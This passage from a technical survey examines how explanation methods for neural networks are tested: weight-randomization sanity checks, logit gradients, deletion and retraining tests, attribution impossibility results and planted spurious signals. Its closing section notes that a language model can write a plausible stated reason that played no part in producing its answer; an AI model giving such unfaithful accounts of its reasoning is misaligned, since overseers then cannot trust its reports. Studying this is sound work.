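Multiplying many non-negative matrices tends to produce nearly the same result from different starting scores. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes three quarters of its score to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other. The starting scores are $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". After five layers, the scores are about $(0.516,\,0.484)$ and $(0.484,\,0.516)$. After ten layers, both are $(0.50,\,0.50)$ to two decimal places, so the two explanations are practically the same.

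Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the matrices settle towards a limit, and some special cases are excluded, their product approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has the form $C=c\gamma^{T}$, so

$$Cv=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The starting scores affect only the number $\gamma^{T}v$, which scales the whole map up or down. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, so that effect disappears. Matrices with negative entries do not always behave this way. For example, the matrix with rows $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ rotates every list by the same angle, so two lists at right angles stay that way after any number of layers.

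The effect is large in real networks. Sixt and colleagues used LRP with the $z^+$ rule to explain VGG16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and the two maps were nearly identical. They also sent two random lists of scores back through each network and measured the cosine of the angle between them at every layer. For most of the modified rules, it rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. With the $z^+$ rule, the cosine rose that high even in a six-layer network.

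DeepLIFT, the exception, tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets them influence each other at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its scores converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of negative scores causes the problem.

The matrix argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because applying a ReLU to the gradient is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a common account of Guided Backpropagation, the $z^+$ rule and the related method RectGrad, based on how closely the scores that a rule passes back align with the input. This account requires milder assumptions than the earlier theories. It implies that changing the weights alters the map only if the change breaks the alignment.

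For these methods, failing the weight test reveals a real defect, but how much it matters depends on what the map is used for. Other researchers had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues think a map without information from the later layers might be acceptable there, because low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the whole brain is affected. Such a map would be a poor guide to which animal led to a model's classification of a photograph with a cat and a dog.

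### When an accurate map should stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that an accurate method can also do badly on the weight test. The usual version randomizes from the output downwards, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Write the network as

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the intact lower layers and $g$ for the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to some feature of the input, then no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on that feature.

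Suppose a lender's network drops the applicant's postcode in its first layer. Randomizing the later layers makes the network's decisions erratic, but they still cannot depend on the postcode. A faithful explanation would therefore give the postcode a score of zero before and after randomization. A similarity measure would count this agreement between the two explanations against the method.

Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG16 when they kept the network intact up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. LRP maps showed the surface of a lake, a patch of skin and an area of grass as irrelevant both before and after randomization. These areas already had little effect on the activations at layer 12.

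Features that produce strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose that a neuron in the first randomized layer receives two equally large groups of activations, and that every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. The new weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution will exceed it with a probability of at most

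$$\frac12-\frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi}\approx0.03$$

The randomized layers therefore usually respond most to the places where the trained layers below are most active. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron and rely on experiments for whole networks.

Some architectures preserve even more. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy activations past a block of layers and add them back in afterwards. If the block contains the randomized weights $\theta$, the network is approximately

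$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

and randomization cannot affect $B$. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34 and compared its 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores were strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed either, and when they divided it by route, the part that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker part that came through the random weights was very different. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little.

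This is a good reason not to penalize a method for maps that change slowly as randomization moves down the network. The defence is weaker once every weight is random, because no trained lower layers remain to preserve anything. Guided Backpropagation still reproduces the input image then, and the calculation by Nie and colleagues explains this without referring to what the network responds to.

### The choice of task

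The images can also determine the test's result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. Even a random network therefore responds to the digit, so correct maps for the trained and random networks might both show it. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one centred object, could have a similar effect. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter explains.

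Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to recognize the added shape and another to recognize the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon.

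Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided Backpropagation's maps for a network trained on the paired pictures highlighted only the espresso, whereas its maps for a random network highlighted both pictures. The evidence is a set of example images, but the differences are obvious.

Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation only recovers the image. Yona and Greenfeld's result is compatible with that finding if training on the pairs taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, because the trained convolutional weights determine which patches reach the map. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks show that the map can reflect what a network has learned to disregard, but they do not test whether the map can separate the reasons for one class from the reasons for another when the network uses both objects.

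Randomization test results from images may not apply to other data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on text and found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly.

### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began investigating because two ways of evaluating saliency maps ranked the methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly on the weight randomization test but well on an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image and records how far the network's score falls.

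They ran the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Replacing the top regions from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP reduced the class probability much more than replacing those from the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

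Binder and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust rankings from the weight test. They concede that occlusion is also imperfect, because it uses unnatural images and the result depends on how the experimenter covers each region. But it examines the trained model that people will use, rather than a random one as the weight test does.

Sixt and colleagues' results suggest another interpretation. They note that standard image collections usually show one object class per picture, which hides that a method produces the same map for every class. A map that marks the main object regardless of class would do well on an occlusion test with such pictures, because covering the object removes the evidence for its class. Photographs with two objects, such as a dog and a cat, would help test this. If the map for "dog" also marks the cat, covering the marked regions in order should reduce the "dog"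 score less efficiently than covering regions marked by a map of the dog alone.

Both readings could be partly right. Guided Backpropagation might help find the part of a photograph that matters without helping to explain why the network chose one label over another. A single ranking of methods by "faithfulness" would hide that difference.

### Random noise gets an excellent score

A worthless explanation can pass the weight test. Binder and colleagues show this with the formula for the structural similarity index. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, it is

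$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\,m_A m_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\operatorname{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The first fraction is never larger than 1 in absolute value. If the maps are unrelated, the expected covariance is zero, and the SSIM is then at most

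$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

With variances of 0.05 and $C_2=0.0009$, this is $0.0009/0.1009$, or about 0.009. A method that ignores the model and fills the map with random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. A faithful method could produce maps that keep some structure after randomization because the lower layers are intact. If the means are equal and the covariance is 0.025, its SSIM is $0.0509/0.1009$, or about 0.50, so ranking by SSIM would put the random numbers ahead of the faithful method.

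Changing the similarity measure does not help much. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. This difference is about 2 for unrelated maps with means near zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in their experiments.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from one input to the next that they statistically resemble noise. Some of the good scores for gradient methods may come from that noise, and the weight test cannot separate its effect from the effect of the weights. Running an explanation method twice on the same trained network would detect a random number generator but not a noisy gradient, which is the same every time.

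### Two logits and the same decision

A map can also depend on the weights in a perfectly regular way and still be wrong about the decision. Classifiers usually compute a number for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the probability of the first is

$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, so every probability is unchanged. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i+\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function.

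For example, let $s$ be a loan applicant's income in thousands, and let $b$ be 1 for postcode B and 0 for postcode A. Networks P and Q both approve applicants with $s > 30$, but Q also adds the term $g=5b$ to each logit.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approval logit | $s-30$ | $s-30+5b$ |
| Refusal logit | $0$ | $5b$ |
| Difference, which sets the probability | $s-30$ | $s-30$ |
| Gradient of the approval logit (income, postcode) | $(1,0)$ | $(1,5)$ |

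Someone who explains Q with the gradient of its approval logit would report that the postcode matters five times as much as income, even though changing the postcode never changes Q's probabilities. The explanation would still pass the weight test, because randomizing Q's weights changes the gradient. For instance, if the approval logit's weights for income and postcode became −2 and 3, the gradient would be $(-2,3)$.

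The gradient $(1,5)$ accurately describes one step of Q's computation, since Q calculates $5b$ and adds it to the approval logit, but it is unfaithful to Q's behaviour. Depending on the weights is therefore a much weaker property than depending on what determined the decision. Many saliency methods, including the original gradient maps and GradCAM, use logits.

Networks P and Q are artificial, but the gradients of ordinary networks could also be arbitrary, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why they look meaningful instead. They hypothesized that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with an added objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became more structured and scored better as explanations, although accuracy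 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear gradient map may partly show what a typical image of the class looks like rather than what the network used to distinguish that class from others.

Using probabilities in place of logits removes this particular problem. With two classes,

$$\nabla p_1=p_1(1-p_1)(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2)$$

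and $\nabla g$ cancels in the subtraction, so P and Q get the same map. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could likewise produce networks with the same outputs and the same probability gradients but very different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that occlusion tests, too, should measure changes in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit may reflect only the implicit model. Even so, they show that two networks with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients, so avoiding logits is not a complete solution.

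### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the weight test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT deals with noisy gradients. It adds random noise to the input to make $N$ slightly different copies, averages the explanations of those copies for each network, and then compares the averages:

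$$\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ and $\hat e_i$ are the explanations of copy $i$ from the original and randomized networks, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, because using more made little difference. They also randomize layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers do not pass information to randomized layers above them.

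With smoothing, the gradient methods did worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These reductions are small, so either noise accounts for only a minor part of the gap, or averaging 50 copies leaves most of the noise in place.

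Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network at once and calculates how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{b}p_b\log p_b$$

The experimenter finds the entropy $\xi$ by sorting the scores in a map into bins, where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. A faithful method should give a positive result, because a random network's outputs are less informative and its explanations should be too. If 70% of a map's scores fall in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is about 0.94. If randomization spreads the scores evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is about 0.47.

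This stops random numbers from doing well, because they are equally complex before and after randomization and so get a result near zero. One new problem is that entropy ignores where the scores are, so a map that moved from the bird to the sky without changing its mix of values would also get zero. Another is that if a random network's output does not depend on the input, the correct map is flat, but a perfectly flat map has an entropy of 0 and gets −1, the lowest possible result.

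Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and after randomization none produced explanations as complex as a random map. They conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms, but this depends on their assumption that a faithful explanation should become as disordered as the random network's output.

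Researchers who have since used the repaired tests disagree on how to interpret them. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) evaluated 90 image classifiers, which were snapshots of three architectures at different stages of training. GradCAM's scores on the original test and both repaired versions were zero or very small throughout. Göller and colleagues treat lower scores as better on all three tests, which would make GradCAM nearly perfect, but they attribute its scores to noise and conclude that the tests do not suit GradCAM. Noise may not be the reason, since GradCAM's scores were just as low on Smooth MPRT, which is designed to reduce noise. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to score above zero on Efficient MPRT, so under their interpretation GradCAM's score on that test would be neutral.

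Newer work still has the weakness that Binder and colleagues found. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initializes ten randomly chosen layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Taking the absolute value helps because a map that only flips its signs, as some did in Sixt and colleagues' tests, does not count as changed. But unrelated noise has a correlation of about zero, so it scores close to the maximum of 1.

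The Random Logit test keeps the weights fixed and changes the class being explained. The experimenter explains the same image once for the correct class and once for another, then compares the two maps. Sixt and colleagues found an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods whose scores converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The test directly detects the fault in Guided Backpropagation, although noise that differs between classes would still score well. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses this test together with Efficient MPRT.

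### Rejecting a method and approving one

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had any effect on the explanations, not to rank methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld doubt that even a yes-or-no test can distinguish between commonly used methods, since the two they examined both passed on their tasks.

A failure is most informative when the experimenter has randomized every weight, the network's outputs have changed, and the image contains several things the network might have used. If the map still looks the same, an auditor has good reason to reject the method as an account of what the network learned. A failure after randomizing only the top layers, or on pictures of single digits, is much weaker evidence.

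Under any of these conditions, passing the test cannot show that an explanation method is faithful. The gradient of network Q's approval logit would pass a test that randomized every weight, but a refused applicant who relied on it would still wrongly conclude that their postcode mattered. Finding that error requires changing the applicant's postcode and running the network again.

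## Testing stated reasons by changing the input

The most direct test of a stated reason is to change the feature it cites, keep every other feature the same, and run the model again. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns 20,000 and gives the reason "income is below 30,000". An investigator can resubmit the application with an income of 31,000 and nothing else altered. In general, the test compares

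$$f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_p)\quad\text{with}\quad f(x_1,\dots,x'_j,\dots,x_p)$$

where $x_j$ is the cited feature and $x'_j$ is its new value.

If the new application succeeds, the refusal depended on income. This does not show that the threshold is 30,000, because a threshold of 25,000 would give the same two results. Checking the number requires a third application with an income of 29,000. The test shows only how the model behaves, not its internal steps.

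Explanations of a model's decisions about text or images usually highlight words or pixels without specifying what to replace them with. Researchers therefore tend to delete or cover the highlighted part and measure how far the model's score falls.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores for models that classify text. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

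$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the deletion, which is odd if the deleted words were its reason.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the explanation's words, the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If those words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. With only two classes, removing the words also changes the decision, since 0.4 is below 0.5.

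An attribution scores every word, so the experimenter has to choose how many of the top words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also measured how well each method's scores matched passages that people had marked as evidence. On movie reviews, they found:

| Method | Match with human markings (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
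|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights matched the human markings best, but LIME did better on both deletion scores, so the most plausible explanations were not the most faithful by these measures.

The score from deleting random words is a baseline for judging the others, and it differs between models and tasks. Deleting random words from movie reviews gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058. For a different, less accurate model that answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, deleting random words gave 0.000 and LIME reached only 0.028. A comprehensiveness of 0.05 would therefore be worse than random for the first model but better than any method DeYoung and colleagues tried on the second.

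### Inputs unlike the training data

A review with its main adjectives removed, or a photograph covered in grey squares, is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's score might fall because the missing part mattered or because the input is unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a model's accuracy falls because altered images are unfamiliar to it. ResNet-50, an image classifier, got 76.68% of ImageNet photographs right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

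Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by an attribution method, replaced the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more accurate the attribution, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. They repeated each training run five times to allow for chance.

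The first check of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. In a later occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, which used blurred patches to keep the images closer to real ones, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient. The two tests therefore give conflicting evidence about whether Guided Backpropagation finds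 the pixels that matter.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different model from the one people want explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Among the four loan applicants, income and postcode each predict the decision perfectly. If an experimenter deleted everyone's income and retrained, the new model would learn the postcode rule and make no mistakes. ROAR would then give the explanation "because of income" the worst possible score, even if the original model used only income.

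Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing proportions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show that the last of a group of interchangeable features had been removed. This can show that such a group exists, but not which of its features the original model used.

ROAR also rewards a property that has nothing to do with the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) begins with a small counterexample. An input consists of two independent coin flips, and the correct label is the first. One model relies on the first coin and another on the second, and an accurate attribution ranks the coin each model uses first. For the second model, ROAR removes the second coin, and the retrained network still predicts the label perfectly, so the accurate attribution gets the worst score. An attribution that always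 ranks the first coin on top gets the best score for both models, although it contains no information about either.

Blurring saliency maps of photographs similarly improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and their scores on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. The scores seem to improve because of the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues deleted half of each image at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Blurring a map makes the test delete solid patches, which hide more of the bird.

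This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best in the original ROAR experiment, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The two methods' advantage could come partly from deleting compact areas rather than from better identifying what the network used.

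Another remedy is to train the original model on incomplete inputs, so that deletions are familiar to it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, treat this as part of the definition of faithfulness. Their first condition, agreement, says that an explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the input:

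$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's score, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second condition, validity, requires training to have covered the kind of change that the test makes. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in randomly hidden words, so a hidden word is a normal input for it.

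Hiding random words during training allows deletion tests on the model that people use. It does not help an auditor whose model was trained without hidden words. A deletion test also hides the most informative words rather than random ones, so it could still produce inputs that were rare in training.

Unfamiliar inputs also allow a model's builder to manipulate the scores. Hsia and colleagues showed that a builder can raise both comprehensiveness and sufficiency (scored so that higher is better) without changing the model's decisions or explanations for ordinary texts.

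### Features that overlap

Some features cannot change separately. A loan application might list income, debt payments and the ratio between them. If an investigator raises the income but holds the payments and the ratio fixed, the application contradicts itself, and the model's decision is one that no real applicant could receive. Adjusting the ratio to match makes the application consistent, but then two inputs have changed and the result does not show which one the model used. If the decision changes, the investigator can still conclude that at least one of them mattered.

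Ordinary correlation between features is less of a problem. An application that combines a poor postcode with a high income may be unusual, but it is possible. Avoiding all unusual combinations causes a different error, because SHAP can then give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as with the four loan applicants.

Redundant reasons complicate these tests even when every feature can change freely. Suppose a lender declines anyone who earns less than 30,000 or owes more than 10,000, and an applicant meets both conditions.

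| Income (thousands) | Debts (thousands) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | declined |
| 40 | 15 | declined |
| 20 | 5 | declined |
| 40 | 5 | approved |

Raising only the income doesn't change the decision, and neither does reducing only the debts. Someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although each was enough on its own for a refusal. The right test depends on the explanation. Raising the income shows that "You would have been approved with a higher income" is false. To test "Your income was low enough for a refusal", which is true, one would keep the income at 20,000 and vary everything else.

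Comprehensiveness still works when reasons are redundant if the explanation lists all of them, since the experimenter deletes them together. If the explanation lists only one, the experimenter has to guess which other features could have taken its place. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 features have more than a million subsets.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

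In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot safely replace running the model many times on changed inputs. With these methods, a positive score for income does not reliably mean that a higher income would help, and a score of zero does not reliably mean that income makes no difference.

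The theorem applies to attributions that are complete and linear. Write $\Phi_j$ for the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ for the baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole collection of them. Completeness means, as for Integrated Gradients, that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, averaged over $\mu$ if it holds several inputs:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

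Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model.

There are also assumptions about the setting. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour within that range, it contains models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

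Now suppose a user wants to decide, from the attribution alone, whether a model has local behaviour A or local behaviour B. Let specificity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "A" for any model with behaviour A, and let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "B" for any model with behaviour B. The theorem states that, whatever rule the user follows,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

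Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "B" gives 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Models with a single input $t$ illustrate the idea behind the proof. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness fixes the score at $f(1)-f(0)$, which does not determine the shape of $f$ near 1.

| | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
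|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Output at 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

If straight lines connect these points, all three models receive the same attribution, even though a small increase in $t$ raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. The score is correct about how the output at 1 compares with the output at the baseline, but it doesn't show the effect of small changes, which applicants often want to know.

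Bilodeau and colleagues are particularly concerned about an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. The theorem's assumption of continuous values does not strictly hold there, because a trial either applies a criterion or does not, but the inference can still fail. If a criterion raises the result by 1 when applied first and lowers it by 1 when applied after another, its Shapley value is zero, even though it changes the result in both cases.

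The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might not be the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For individual features, they asked whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and running the network each time.

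SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but none did well on images. The image test was harsh, since the features were single pixels and people normally look at whole regions of a saliency map. The tabular results are more worrying, because lenders and hospitals often use tabular data.

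A direct query avoids the theorem because it supplies information that the attribution has thrown away. The rising, falling and flat models have the same score, but running each of them once at $t=1.2$ tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and a user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ queries at random points, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and detects such a change with probability at least

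$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

A change of that size cannot be arbitrarily narrow, so random queries eventually hit it. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries have about a 92% chance of hitting the change at least once. For ten features that vary together, roughly 20,000 queries are needed.

Small changes like these also keep the input close to the original, so they avoid much of the problem that deletion tests have with unfamiliar inputs. But the user has to know which feature to vary and which question to ask.

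### Dependences that researchers planted

Often nobody knows which feature to vary. A hospital's model might rely on a mark on the X-ray that no one has thought about, and people hope that explanations will reveal this reliance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do by deliberately making models rely on features the researchers had chosen, so that they knew what the explanations should reveal.

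The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class only. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

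They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. For the tag on the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
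| Spurious model against normal model, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods pointed to the tag when the model used it (first row), but they also tended to point to it when the model did not use it (second row). Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in both rows, which fits the finding that it copies visible patterns from the image whether or not they affect the class. A radiologist who saw the tag light up would therefore have only limited evidence that the model used it.

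The third row is about someone who does not suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. For three of the methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar by the paper's rule of thumb. But a hospital with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and a difference between maps does not identify the tag as the cause.

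All four methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them and was less prone to false alarms, but it also struggled with the blur.

In the last part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among those not warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of SmoothGrad, TCAV, and a method that lists influential training images. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those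 who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user does not know the signal in advance, and its subtitle more optimistically suggests that some of them may be effective. A method that succeeds or fails on planted signals may not do the same on real data, and Chaszczewicz gives a similar warning about datasets with known answers in general. The spurious models in the 2022 experiments followed the planted signal at least 85% of the time, but a real model may rely on a shortcut only slightly, alongside legitimate evidence.

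The researchers identified which models relied on the spurious tag without using any explanation, by adding the tag to inputs and observing how the predictions changed. Anyone who suspects a particular tag can run the same test, which is more reliable than a saliency map. An explanation is most useful here for suggesting which features to test, but the experiments indicate that it often fails to suggest the right ones.

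## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

A language model can explain its decisions in words. A lender could give the model an applicant's details and ask for a decision, then for the reason. The model might reply "Declined because income is below 30,000", which is easier to read than a list of scores.

### The explanation is a second output

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes each token from all the text so far. Let $x$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $q$ the request for a reason. The model $M$ produces the answer and then the explanation $e$:

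$$a\sim M(\cdot\mid x),\qquad e\sim M(\cdot\mid x,a,q)$$

The model uses the same weights to produce an answer $a$ and to explain it, but the input for the explanation is longer and contains a different request. The model can reuse activations from when it produced $a$, but it doesn't have to. It can therefore write a plausible reason that had no part in producing $a$.

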